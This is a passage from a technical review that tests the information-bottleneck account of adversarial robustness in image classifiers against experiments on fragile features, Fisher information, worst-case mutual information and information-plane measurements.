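| Ordinary, filtered through an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, filtered through an adversarially trained network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Removing information from the pictures produced some robustness, but only when an adversarially trained network determined what to remove. Filtering through an ordinary network also removed information, but the result was no more robust than before. Robustness therefore depends on which information the filter removes, whereas a bottleneck retains information according to how well it predicts the label.

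The experiment also counts against explanations that attribute fragility only to the network. With the same design and training method, a network trained on the original pictures was fragile, while one trained on the filtered pictures was moderately robust. Ilyas and colleagues therefore consider near-linearity, which Goodfellow and colleagues emphasised, an insufficient explanation. They add that less linear classifiers haven't proved more robust.

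### Criticisms and replies

The online journal Distill published six comments on the paper, with replies. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) argued that robust features account for part of the result with random targets. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random relabelling removes its correlation with the label, but the attack then nudges each picture towards its new label, which can restore a faint correlation. A network may learn from this correlation if the training set has little else to learn from.

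Goh tested this with a linear classifier that could use only ten robust features. After training on the random-target set, it classified 23.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Goh compares this with 88%, but that appears to be the Restricted ImageNet figure; the CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%. After training on the next-class set, the classifier scored 6.81%, worse than guessing. He concluded that fragile features plausibly explain most of the accuracy in the next-class version.

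Eric Wallace suggested that the new network was merely copying the first one, whose outputs had supplied the labels. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that the new network could not be copying weights, because the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs. It could be copying features, but these would help it classify new pictures only if they predict the label, as the researchers had claimed.

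Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. He attacked one network while requiring ten others, trained on the same task, to keep classifying the picture correctly. He then repeated the next-class experiment with these examples. With an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, he found:

| | Standard PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
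|---|---|---|
| Fools the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy on true labels after training on the examples | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Accuracy on shifted labels after training on the examples | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's examples fooled the attacked network almost every time, but a new network trained on them learned nothing about the true classes. He calls these examples "bugs", meaning that they exploit peculiarities of one network rather than properties of the data.

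Engstrom and colleagues accepted this. They said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that fixing bugs would not remove the ones that do. They also argued that networks trained on the next-class set prefer fragile features to robust ones, because accuracy was 43.7% on true labels and 16.2% on shifted labels. In Nakkiran's own run with standard PGD, however, accuracy was higher on the shifted labels, at 40.4% against 23.7%. With an ℓ2 attack, it was higher on the true labels again, at 33.2% against 27.3%. The evidence that fragile features exist therefore looks strong, but how much a network prefers them depends on the set-up.

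Nakkiran also called the definition of a fragile feature vacuous. For any robust feature, one can construct a fragile one that agrees with it on every ordinary picture and differs only on pictures that never occur. The network described earlier, which made mistakes only on such pictures, is an example. This is also a problem for bottleneck theory, because the two features have the same I(X;T) and I(T;Y), so the objective has the same value for both.

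Another construction is more favorable to premise 2. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) combines a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one, and the mixture counts as fragile under the definition. A bottleneck could in principle remove the useless part. But such mixtures can't explain the next-class result, because the attack would reverse only the useless part. The new network would then connect the useful part with the wrong class and do badly on the test pictures.

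*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) responds to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* with a rival explanation. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has units, so the features overlap and can interfere with each other.

### Vulnerability from memorised noise

Nakkiran also constructed a task without fragile features. The pictures are all black or all white, with slight random noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a pixel scale from −1 to 1, a simple linear classifier can withstand perturbations of up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its prediction on almost every test picture. The network was still robust after one epoch, before it had memorised the wrong labels.

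Premise 2 describes this kind of vulnerability. The network can fit the wrong labels only by using the pixel noise, which predicts nothing about new pictures. The ideal bottleneck keeps one bit, black or white, and discards the noise.

However, a bottleneck trained on those 10,000 pictures might not find this solution. Every training picture is different, so a network can memorise the label for each one and output it. On the training set, that output holds 1 bit about the input and 1 bit about the given label, so its objective is −1 + β. The black-or-white bit also holds 1 bit about the input, but it agrees with only 90% of the given labels, so its objective is −0.53 + β. Minimising the objective therefore favours memorisation over the black-or-white bit at every β, unless something else, such as noise in the code or a smooth encoder, makes memorisation difficult.

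### What a bottleneck does with two features

The objective can also keep or discard a fragile feature for reasons unrelated to its fragility. Take a balanced label and two binary features that agree with it 95% and 90% of the time, with independent errors. Compare a representation that keeps only the stronger feature with one that keeps both:

| Representation T | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | Objective at β = 0.1 | Objective at β = 0.3 |
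|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger feature | 1 bit | 0.714 bits | −0.61 | −0.41 |
| Both features | 1.584 bits | 0.829 bits | −0.67 | −0.35 |

Including the weaker feature adds 0.115 bits of information about the label and 0.584 bits about the input. Of these two options, the bottleneck therefore keeps both features when β is below 0.115 / 0.584, or about 0.20, and drops the weaker one when β is above that value. The calculation doesn't involve ε, so the result is the same whichever feature is fragile.

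Compression helps if the weaker feature is the fragile one. An attacker who reverses that feature can cut the classifier's confidence from 99.4% to 68%, although the stronger feature still decides the answer. With two fragile features of this strength, the attacker can change the answer, because together they outweigh the robust one. A classifier that uses all three features is right 98.1% of the time on unaltered inputs but always wrong under attack. At β = 0.1, the bottleneck keeps all three features. When β is above 0.20, it drops both fragile ones, and accuracy is 95% with or without an attack.

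Compression hurts robustness when the robust feature is the weaker predictor. Above 0.20, the bottleneck keeps only the fragile feature, and robust accuracy is zero. An ordinary classifier with both features would do no better, since it would rely on the stronger one, but adversarial training could make it rely on the robust feature and reach 90%. Once the bottleneck has dropped that feature, training the classifier later cannot recover it. The two measurements described earlier are an example, because the fragile one was the better predictor.

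If both features predict the label perfectly, they always agree on ordinary inputs. A representation that keeps either or both then holds 1 bit of information about the input and 1 bit about the label, so the bottleneck objective is −1 + β in every case and favors none of these choices. Even when the ideal bottleneck drops the fragile feature, training may not find that solution. Korshunova and colleagues saw this in a toy problem, where a trained bottleneck model used the fragile feature.

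The information bottleneck objective can't distinguish fragile features from robust ones because mutual information doesn't depend on the distances between inputs. In *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck*, Pensia, Jog and Loh (2019) point out that scaling down a measurement makes it easier to reverse but doesn't change which features the objective selects. They add a separate penalty on the representation's sensitivity to small changes in the input.

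### Using a bottleneck to separate the two kinds

Kim, Lee and Ro (2022), in *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, used a bottleneck to sort the features in trained networks. The features were the channels of the last convolutional layer, each of which detects some pattern across the picture. For each picture, they added random noise to every channel and adjusted the amounts to keep the prediction close to the true label. A penalty weighted by β kept the noise near each channel's natural variation. They called a channel robust if it tolerated more noise than a set threshold, and non-robust otherwise.

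They then passed only one group of channels to the rest of the network and set the others to zero. For an adversarially trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was:

| Pictures | All channels | Robust channels | Non-robust channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 79.73% | 99.87% | 34.82% |
| FGSM | 51.28% | 99.58% | 22.82% |
| PGD | 44.71% | 99.38% | 20.64% |

The sorting procedure behind the 99% figures uses the true label of each picture, which a real classifier doesn't have, so the figures don't demonstrate a nearly perfect defence. Even on unaltered pictures, the chosen channels did 20 points better than the whole network. The procedure evidently selects channels that favour the correct answer, so the result can't show that those channels are robust in general.

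Kim and colleagues also sorted the channels of images that PGD had successfully attacked. They found that the non-robust channels alone gave the attack's wrong class for 93.43% of these images, and took this as evidence that non-robust features cause adversarial examples. The sorting may explain part of this result too, because channels that still favour the true class tend to go into the robust group.

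A further experiment suggests that the division between robust and non-robust channels is less sharp, since an attacker can evidently exploit both. An attack that strengthened the gradients of non-robust channels reduced accuracy from 79.7% to 27.4%, and the same attack on the robust channels reduced it to 35.9%.

Raising β first improved accuracy with the robust channels and then reduced it. Beyond β = 5.0, the non-robust channels gave higher accuracy than the robust ones in some networks. The threshold may explain this reversal. It equals the largest natural variation of any channel, and the penalty is smallest when each channel's noise matches its own natural variation. A very large β therefore pushes every channel's noise below the threshold, whatever the channel's real sensitivity.

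### Networks that ignore too much

Discarding information can also cause errors. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) studied what they call excessive invariance, where a network gives the same output for pictures that people would put in different classes.

Researchers built a network that can run backwards, so its full output keeps all the information in the picture. For ImageNet, 1,000 of the output numbers are class scores, and the rest play no part in classification. The researchers combined the class scores from one picture with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second picture but received exactly the class scores of the first. The network was reasonably accurate, with an ImageNet error rate of 29.5%, compared with 28.7% for VGG19, a common design. A gradient-based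 version of the attack revealed the same failure in ResNet152, which is not reversible.

Jacobsen and colleagues blame cross-entropy, the usual training loss. It rewards class scores for containing information about the label, but once a few features determine the label, using others barely lowers the loss. The network might ignore an object's shape if texture is enough. A bottleneck also discourages using extra features, because it penalizes keeping any redundant feature that isn't an exact copy of one already kept.

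Their remedy instead forces label information into the class scores. A second classifier is trained to predict the label from the unused output numbers, while the main network is trained to make it fail. They proved that if this training succeeds completely, the scores keep all the label information even after an attacker alters the data. The proof assumes that the attack doesn't make the unused numbers more informative about the label, and that the scores and unused numbers don't contain more information about it in combination than separately.

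These pictures can differ greatly from the originals, so they aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found the same failure within a fixed ε. They altered MNIST digits until people read them as a different digit, without changing any pixel by more than ε. At ε = 0.4, a black pixel can rise to 0.4 and a white one can fall to 0.6, enough to fade one stroke and suggest another.

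The experiment started from 100 test digits. For each one, an automated method searched for the closest training image of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations. At ε = 0.4, the automated method changed the digit that people saw in 37% of cases, and altering the images by hand did so in 88%. At ε = 0.3, the figures were 21% for the automated method and 26% by hand.

The researchers then tested a network that was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87% of test digits under any perturbation of up to 0.4. It agreed with people on only 60% of the digits altered by the automated attack and 12% of those altered by the manual one. The guarantee caused these errors because it required the network to give the original answer even when the digit had become a different one. Tramèr and colleagues found that more robust networks disagreed with people more often. Jacobsen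 (2019) had likewise reported in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that networks trained to be robust were more vulnerable to such changes than undefended ones.

Robust accuracy doesn't count this failure because it assumes that the true class stays the same everywhere within ε. If some images are closer to another class than others are, no single ε avoids the problem. An ε small enough for those images leaves the rest open to larger perturbations that don't change their class. Tramèr and colleagues proved that building a distance measure that always matches human judgement is as hard as the classification task itself. They studied MNIST because it was the only image task with strongly robust networks. They expect the trade-off to appear on other tasks once networks resist larger perturbations.

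### What survives of premise 2

Some adversarial perturbations do exploit information that doesn't help predict the label, so a weaker version of premise 2 holds. Nakkiran's black and white pictures are the clearest example, and his attack shows that such perturbations also exist for networks trained on photographs. His experiments didn't test whether a bottleneck would remove the weaknesses his attack exploits.

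Other perturbations reverse features that do predict the label. A bottleneck removes these features only if they are weak predictors relative to the information needed to encode them, and it may remove robust features for the same reason. None of these experiments measured how much of an ordinary network's vulnerability comes from each source, so we can't use premise 2 to predict how much compression should improve robustness.

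## Information about the input and sensitivity to small changes

Premise 3 is that a representation carrying less information about the input changes less when the input changes slightly. The rule that checks whether pixel values add up to a multiple of 1,000 is a counterexample, but a contrived one, so the premise could still hold for the kinds of representation that networks learn.

### Invertible transformations

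Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, object that mutual information stays the same under any invertible transformation of T, so it doesn't measure how far apart the values of T are. Suppose T takes the values 1 to 8 equally often, with 1 to 4 for cats and 5 to 8 for dogs. T then holds 3 bits about the picture and 1 bit about the label. Renumbering the cat values as 1, 3, 5 and 7 and the dog values as 2, 4, 6 and 8 changes neither quantity. But before the renumbering, a shift of 1 in T could change the class for only two of the eight values, and afterwards it can do so for all eight.

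This doesn't by itself make the network easier to fool. An attacker changes the picture, and if the later layers decode the new numbers correctly, every picture, perturbed or not, gets the same class as before. Pensia and colleagues even treat this invariance as desirable, because merely transforming a feature shouldn't make it more robust.

The more serious problem, as with fragile features, is that rescaling the input doesn't change mutual information either. Rescaling does change Fisher information about the input, which measures how strongly the distribution of T changes when the input moves slightly. Dividing a measurement by 100 raises the Fisher information for that measurement by a factor of 10,000. Most attempts to repair premise 3 therefore use Fisher information or something similar. The HSIC bottleneck instead uses a measure of dependence that is sensitive to distance.

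### One Gaussian input

Fisher information requires a noisy representation, where each input x gives a cloud of possible codes with density p(t|x). It is the average squared length of the gradient of log p(t|x) with respect to the input:

Φ(T|X) = average of ‖∇ₓ log p(t|x)‖²

In the simplest case, premise 3 holds. Let X be a Gaussian input with variance 1, and let T = aX + N, where N is Gaussian noise with variance 1. The gain a determines how strongly the code responds to the input. Then

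I(X;T) = ½ log₂(1 + a²)

Φ(T|X) = a²

so reducing the gain reduces both. When a² is 15, T holds 2 bits about X. Shifting the input by 0.2 moves the cloud by 0.77 times the standard deviation of the noise, and the old and new clouds overlap by 70%. When a² is 3, T holds 1 bit, the cloud moves by 0.35, and the overlap is 86%.

Even here, Fisher information grows in proportion to the squared gain, a², but mutual information grows only with its logarithm. Raising a² from 3 to 15 adds 1 bit of mutual information and 12 to the Fisher information. Raising it from 1,023 to 4,095 also adds 1 bit, but it adds 3,072 to the Fisher information. A penalty on I(X;T) therefore does little to limit further increases in sensitivity when a code already responds very strongly to an input.

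### Several inputs

With several independent inputs, each with its own gain and its own noise, mutual information and sensitivity can move in opposite directions. An attacker with an ℓ2 limit can put the whole perturbation into the most sensitive input, so the largest squared gain gives the worst-case sensitivity:

| Squared gains | I(X;T) | Worst-case sensitivity | Fisher information |
|---|---|---|---|
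| 15 on one input, 0 on two others | 2 bits | 15 | 15 |
| 3 on each of three inputs | 3 bits | 3 | 9 |
| 0.1 on each of 784 inputs | 53.9 bits | 0.1 | 78.4 |

The code with 53.9 bits is 150 times less sensitive in the worst case than the code with 2 bits. Fisher information can mislead too, because it sums the sensitivities to all the inputs, and many small sensitivities can have a large total.

If the code isn't linear, premise 3 can fail even with a single input. Let X be the same Gaussian input, and let T be 1 with probability ½ + 0.45 sin(kX) and 0 otherwise. T carries about 0.34 bits of information about X whether k is 10 or 100, but the Fisher information rises from about 56 to about 5,600 because the probability oscillates faster as X changes.

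There is a reliable relationship in the opposite direction. Pensia and colleagues proved an upper limit on I(X;T) that depends on Fisher information. For n independent Gaussian inputs with variance 1, their result becomes

I(X;T) ≤ (n/2) log₂(1 + Φ/n)

With three inputs and a Fisher information of 9, the limit is 3 bits, which the second code in the table reaches. So a representation with low sensitivity must be compressed. Premise 3 requires the converse, that a compressed representation must have low sensitivity, and the examples above show that this is false.

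### What adversarial training does to Fisher information

Terzi and colleagues used Fisher information to connect adversarial training with the bottleneck. They measured how far apart the clouds for x and x + δ are by their Kullback–Leibler divergence D. For a small perturbation of length ε, the worst case is approximately

max D[ p(t|x+δ) ‖ p(t|x) ] ≈ (ε²/2) vᵀSv

The matrix S describes the sensitivity of T at x in every direction, and v is a unit vector in the most sensitive direction. In the Gaussian examples, S is diagonal, with the squared gains as its diagonal entries. With ε = 0.2, the worst-case divergence is 0.3 nats for the 2-bit code and 0.06 nats for the 3-bit code.

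The same expansion explains why training on random noise is a poor substitute for adversarial training. Random noise of the same size spreads across all n directions, so its average effect is ε²/(2n) times the sum of the sensitivities. If a code responds to only one of 784 pixels, the worst perturbation has 784 times the average effect of random noise.

Adversarial training tries to keep the network's output stable under the worst perturbation. Terzi and colleagues conclude that it penalises Fisher information about the input and therefore compresses much as an information bottleneck does.

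To support the claim about compression, they needed a finite measure of information, since an adversarially trained network is normally deterministic. They used effective information, which Achille and Soatto introduced in later work. It is the mutual information between the input and the network's activations after Gaussian noise is added to the trained weights, with more noise on weights that matter less to the loss. If a detail of the picture reaches the activations only through weights that barely affect the loss, the noise hides it, so it doesn't count towards effective information. The justification is that SGD also disturbs the weights during training, so the classifier can't have relied on such details.

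Terzi and colleagues give an approximate formula in which effective information rises with the determinant of the Fisher information matrix (the average of S over inputs). The determinant is the product of the sensitivities in perpendicular directions, but adversarial training directly limits only the largest one. Suppose training changes two sensitivities from 100 and 1 to 20 and 20. The largest sensitivity falls by a factor of five, but the product rises from 100 to 400, so the formula gives 1 bit more effective information. The conclusion therefore depends on the further assumption that the smaller sensitivities don't rise too much as the largest one falls.

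The experimental evidence is also indirect. Terzi and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different values of ε and calculated how much noise the weights could tolerate. Networks trained with a larger ε tolerated more noise, which means that the Fisher information of their weights was lower. They took this as evidence that a network can become robust without a smaller slope with respect to the input. But the noise calculation measures sensitivity to changes in the weights. Sensitivity to changes in the input also depends on the slope, which the calculation doesn't include.

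The size of the weights may also affect the measurement. ResNets normally use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values to a standard spread. Doubling the weights before this step leaves the outputs essentially unchanged but cuts the weights' Fisher information to about a quarter. In a separate comparison, Terzi and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced the size of the weights only when ε was above 1, so networks trained with different ε can have weights of different sizes.

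### Reconstructing pictures from robust features

If one starts from random noise and adjusts it until its activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network match a photograph's, the result resembles the photograph. Ilyas and colleagues used this method to filter their training pictures, and it works even for photographs unlike those in the training set. This seems to contradict the idea that robust networks compress their input by discarding irrelevant detail, because the detail can be recovered.

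Terzi and colleagues reply that the detail remains in the activations, but the classifier doesn't use it. To show this, they repeated the reconstruction with fresh noise in the weights at every step. They call the result an effective image, because it keeps only the information that survives the noise. Some effective images also reveal the network's shortcuts, such as the color green, which correlates strongly with the class "frog" in CIFAR-10.

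Their results also suggest that successful reconstruction is a poor measure of how much information a network keeps. Reconstructions were best at an intermediate training ε. At larger values, details began to disappear, as expected if the network were compressing its input, while at smaller values the network was too irregular for the search to find a matching picture. An ordinary network may therefore retain just as much detail as an adversarially trained one, but in a form that a gradient-based search can't recover.

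They also tested whether the features were useful for other tasks. They took ResNet-50 networks trained on one dataset and retrained only the final classifier, along with the normalisation step before it, on another. Accuracy on the new task was:

| Original dataset | New task | Adversarially trained | Ordinarily trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 58.3% | 36.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST digits | 88.1% | 64.2% |
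| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 84.7% |
| ImageNet | Dog breeds | 66.3% | 88.4% |

Adversarially trained features did better than ordinary ones on new tasks very different from the original, and worse on similar ones. Telling digits apart is irrelevant to classifying CIFAR-10 photographs, so a minimal representation should have discarded much of the information needed for it. The robust features evidently made that information easier for a simple classifier to use. When Terzi and colleagues retrained each CIFAR-10 network in full on house numbers, the advantage disappeared, with the adversarially trained network scoring 96.5% and the ordinary one 96.6%.

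Effective information can be consistent with these results because it counts only the information that the original classifier uses. But the bottleneck objective penalises all the information in T, whether or not the classifier uses it. Using effective information to reconcile the theory with these results therefore changes the quantity that is supposed to explain robustness.

### A bottleneck with a Fisher penalty

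The sensitivity penalty that Pensia and colleagues added to the bottleneck is Fisher information. With λ for its weight, their robust information bottleneck minimises

−I(T;Y) + βI(X;T) + λΦ(T|X)

They solved several versions exactly for Gaussian data. The best representation is a linear code with added Gaussian noise, as it is for the ordinary bottleneck. Raising λ reduces the gains, and directions drop out one by one. If all inputs have the same variance and there is a single target, the ordinary and robust objectives choose the same direction and can differ only in the gain. The difference between the objectives matters more when the inputs differ in scale.

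One version shows this clearly. It drops the compression term and minimises the mean squared error in predicting Y from T, plus λΦ. Take a target with variance 1 and a single measurement with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ with the target. The solution keeps the measurement only if ρσ is greater than √λ. By contrast, in the Gaussian solution that Zaidi and colleagues describe, converted to the convention used here, the ordinary bottleneck keeps it only if ρ² is greater than β. Applying the two rules to two measurements, each on its own, gives:

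| Measurement | Ordinary bottleneck, β = 0.5 | Fisher penalty, λ = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation 0.6, standard deviation 1 | Drops it (0.36 < 0.5) | Keeps it (0.6 > 0.2) |
| Correlation 0.9, standard deviation 0.1 | Keeps it (0.81 > 0.5) | Drops it (0.09 < 0.2) |

The second measurement predicts the target better than the first but is much easier to disturb. The ordinary bottleneck selects the second measurement, while the Fisher penalty selects the first because it is more robust.

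Fisher information also gives a bound on how many inputs an attacker can affect. Suppose the classifier chooses the class that T most often indicates for a given input, and call the lead of that class over the runner-up, in probability, the margin. Pensia and colleagues proved that, for small ε and any η > 0,

share of inputs whose class no attack can change ≥ share with margin above √η − ε²Φ/η

If 95% of inputs have a margin above 0.5, Φ is 1 and ε is 0.1, then by the bound at least 95 − 4 = 91% of inputs are safe from any ℓ2 attack of that size. If Φ is 25, the subtracted term reaches 100% and the bound guarantees nothing. No such bound can hold with I(X;T) in place of Φ, because of cases like the multiple-of-1,000 rule. The bound with Φ leaves out a term that is negligible only when ε is small enough, so it doesn't certify a network at a particular ε.

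Fisher information describes infinitesimal changes, so its value at a single input can be low even when a decision boundary is nearby, as with the slope of the saturated tanh neuron. Let X be uniform between −1 and 1, and let T be 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−wX)). Raising w from 5 to 50 cuts the Fisher information at x = 0.2 from 4.9 to 0.11, although the boundary stays at 0. But the average over all inputs, which the penalty uses, rises from 2.5 to 25.

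The relationship between information and sensitivity also depends on the norm. Suppose the two sets of weights compared earlier, 784 weights of 0.05 and 16 weights of 0.35, are applied to independent Gaussian inputs with variance 1, and Gaussian noise with variance 1 is added to each output. Both codes hold 0.78 bits about the input and have a Fisher information of 1.96, so a penalty based on ℓ2 sensitivity can't distinguish them. But with the same budget, an ℓ∞ attacker can move the first code seven times as far as the second.

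Pensia and colleagues tested the penalty on MNIST using FGSM with ε = 0.1. Without the penalty, a one-layer network had 14.31% accuracy under attack and a deeper network had 2.6%. Increasing the penalty's weight, λ, raised the one-layer network's accuracy under attack but lowered its accuracy on unaltered digits. The deeper network's accuracy under attack rose at first, then fell as the penalty became too strong. Accuracy was lower under PGD but followed the same pattern. Pensia and colleagues acknowledged that stronger attacks defeated their classifier, so the experiments show an improvement under weak attacks but leave the true robust accuracy unclear.

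### Keeping information under attack

Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, took a different approach. Instead of adding a measure of local sensitivity, they asked how much mutual information an attack can destroy. They define a representation's vulnerability as

largest value of [ I(X;T) − I(X′;T′) ]

where X′ is the input after an attacker has moved each picture by at most ε, and T′ is the resulting representation. This definition involves distance through ε, and it works with any norm.

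It also detects the failure in the earlier two-class example, where flipping every decision left T fully informative about the label. An attacker who wants to destroy information changes only the pictures in one class, so that the network gives every picture the same label. T′ then contains 0 bits of information about the picture instead of 1, so the vulnerability is 1 bit.

Zhu and colleagues proved that vulnerability limits the robust accuracy of every classifier that uses the representation. When the classes are equally common,

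robust accuracy ≤ (lowest I(X′;T′) + 1) / log₂(number of classes)

with information in bits. The reason is that no classifier can reliably identify one of many classes from a code that holds little information. If an attack can remove all the information, a ten-class network can't exceed 30%. For two classes, the limit is always at least 100%, so it excludes nothing. Zhu and colleagues analysed one two-class case separately, where each class is a Gaussian cloud and T is the sign of a weighted sum. In that case, vulnerability and the accuracy lost to attacks constrain each other from both sides. A loss of 40 percentage points, for example, corresponds to a vulnerability between 0.12 and 0.53 bits.

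The general limit is a necessary condition for robustness but can't guarantee it. A representation that copies the picture keeps all the information in the perturbed picture, so the theorem puts no useful limit on it. The classifier that receives the copy can still be as fragile as any other.

On CIFAR-10, they estimated vulnerability by combining MINE with PGD. Networks whose class scores had low vulnerability generally lost less accuracy under attack. One adversarially trained network kept an estimated 1.56 bits under the worst attack, which limits its robust accuracy to at most 77%, while adversarially trained networks scored around 50%. These limits are approximate, because PGD may miss the worst attack and MINE tends to underestimate information. The correlation between vulnerability and lost accuracy is also less informative than it looks, because class scores are so close to the final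 decision that an attack can hardly ruin accuracy without disrupting them.

Their training method is the reverse of compression. It looks for the representation that keeps the most information about the input after the worst attack:

max over representations of [ min over attacks of I(X′;T′) ]

They trained the representation without labels and then trained a small two-layer classifier on it. With an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was:

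| Representation | Classifier training | Unaltered | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises ordinary I(X;T) | Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.2% |
| Maximises ordinary I(X;T) | Adversarial | 29.8% | 15.1% |
| Maximises worst-case information | Ordinary | 62.5% | 14.1% |
| Maximises worst-case information | Adversarial | 52.3% | 31.5% |
| Whole network trained with labels | Adversarial | 70.7% | 40.5% |

Preserving information about the input under attack clearly improved robustness, but maximizing ordinary mutual information did not. PGD was the only attack used, so the true robust accuracies may be lower. The representations that performed better under attack were not designed to be more compressed. In a separate comparison of networks trained with labels, the adversarially trained networks had higher estimates of ordinary mutual information.

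### Compression or smoothness

These repairs replace the bottleneck explanation more than they save it. They all require T to respond gradually, or at least predictably, to small changes in the input, a smoothness assumption missing from the original argument. With that assumption, compression adds little to the explanation. Pensia and colleagues found that removing the compression term from training did no notable harm to the learned representations, and Zhu and colleagues gained robustness with an objective that rewards information about the input.

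A weaker form of the bottleneck argument's first prediction could still be true. Low Fisher information limits mutual information, so robust networks may hold less information about their inputs than fragile ones, at least when both have the same kind of noise. Compression would then be a consequence of robustness. The second prediction loses its theoretical support, because reducing the information in T doesn't necessarily make T less sensitive.

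A defender of the theory could still argue that bottleneck training makes networks smoother in practice. If the penalty reduced all the gains together, as with a single Gaussian input, information and sensitivity would both fall. That depends on the network, its noise and the training method, so only experiments can show whether it happens.

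## Information planes of normally and adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training is the most dependable way to make a network robust, so it should lower I(X;T) if robust networks hold less information about their inputs than fragile ones. Some researchers found that adversarially trained networks do seem to carry less information about their inputs, but others found that they carry more. Much of this disagreement arises because the researchers measured different things.

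### Lower estimates after adversarial training

The most direct comparison is the 2022 study of convolutional networks by Zhang and colleagues. They trained LeNet-5, a small network from the 1990s, on MNIST, and a WideResNet, a more modern design, on CIFAR-10 and on STL-10, a set of larger colour photographs in ten classes. For each dataset, they trained one network normally and another against seven-step PGD, both for 200 epochs. The ℓ∞ limits were 45/255 for MNIST, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for STL-10.

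During training, they regularly ran 5,000 images through each network and estimated I(X;T) and I(T;Y) for five of its layers. They made three estimates of each quantity, one by binning and two by kernel density estimation (an upper and a lower bound). They repeated this with PGD-perturbed images.

The estimates for the adversarially trained networks rose more slowly and ended lower, for both unaltered and perturbed images. Taken alone, this result matches the first prediction.

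But Zhang and colleagues saw almost no compression phase. In the ordinary WideResNet on CIFAR-10, both coordinates rose in all five layers, while in the adversarially trained one the direction of change varied from layer to layer. The robust networks therefore seem to have gained less information about the input in the first place, rather than gaining it and then discarding the irrelevant part, as premise 1 describes.

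The estimates also sometimes broke the data processing inequality, so at least some of the differences between layers come from the estimators.

For a given network, the curves for unaltered and perturbed pictures followed nearly the same course, even though ordinary networks usually lose almost all their accuracy to PGD at these limits. I(T;Y) can stay high when an attack succeeds, as in the earlier two-class example, where every decision flipped but T still determined the label. The information plane can therefore look much the same whether or not an attack greatly reduces the network's accuracy.

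### Accuracy, scale and clustering

Adversarial training changes several things at once, and each could lower the estimates without making the network discard irrelevant detail.

In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, the wider network's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs was 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. If the errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes, the network's decisions carry 2.89 bits about the label after ordinary training and 2.37 after adversarial training. The decisions carry about 3.3 bits about the input in both cases, so the drop in accuracy reduces label information without any compression.

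Zhang and colleagues noted that adversarial training is harder, and their estimates of I(X;T) for an ordinary WideResNet on CIFAR-10 rose during training. A network that lags behind in learning would then have a lower I(X;T) for that reason alone. A useful control would be an ordinary network stopped early, when its accuracy matches that of the robust one. If its I(X;T) were just as low, the robust network's low I(X;T) would have little to do with robustness.

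The size of the activations also affects the estimate of I(X;T). Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, trained small networks on MNIST and measured the distances between the activations of different unaltered digits. In the last hidden layer, the median distance was about 31 in ordinary networks and about 23 in networks trained on FGSM examples with ε = 16/255. If the same amount of noise is added to the activations of both kinds of network, shrinking the activations by that factor lowers the estimate by about 0.4 bits for each independent direction in which they spread well beyond the noise. With ten such directions, the estimate would fall by about 4 bits, although the next layer could undo the shrinking by using larger weights.

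The third is clustering, which Zhang and colleagues pointed out affects the two coordinates differently. If the activations within each class move closer together while the classes stay apart, the estimate of I(X;T) falls but the estimate of I(T;Y) stays the same or rises. In their networks, both estimates were lower after adversarial training. Tighter classes alone would not cause this, but smaller activations or incomplete learning could.

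### Texture and shape

Zhang and colleagues also asked what kind of information each type of network extracts. They distorted images in two ways, fed them to the trained networks and recomputed the lower kernel estimate.

To disturb shape, they cut each picture into a grid of up to 8 × 8 patches and shuffled the patches. To disturb texture, they pushed every pixel value v, on a scale from 0 to 1, towards one end of the scale:

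v′ = ½ + ½ · sign(2v − 1) · |2v − 1|^(2/p)

At p = 2 the picture is unchanged. At p = 1,024, the highest level tested, a pixel value of 0.6 becomes 0.998, so only an outline of light and dark areas remains in each colour.

In the adversarially trained networks, shuffling the patches reduced both estimates in the last layer, but pushing the pixel values to the extremes hardly affected them. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these networks rely mainly on shape. The ordinary networks were more sensitive to the loss of texture, although their results were less regular. Zhang and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples fool ordinary networks by adding texture that belongs to another class, and that small perturbations can't easily change shapes.

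This fits the earlier evidence on fragile features. It also suggests that adversarial training changes which information a network uses, whether or not it changes the amount. The bottleneck objective gives no reason to prefer shape to texture if both predict the label equally well.

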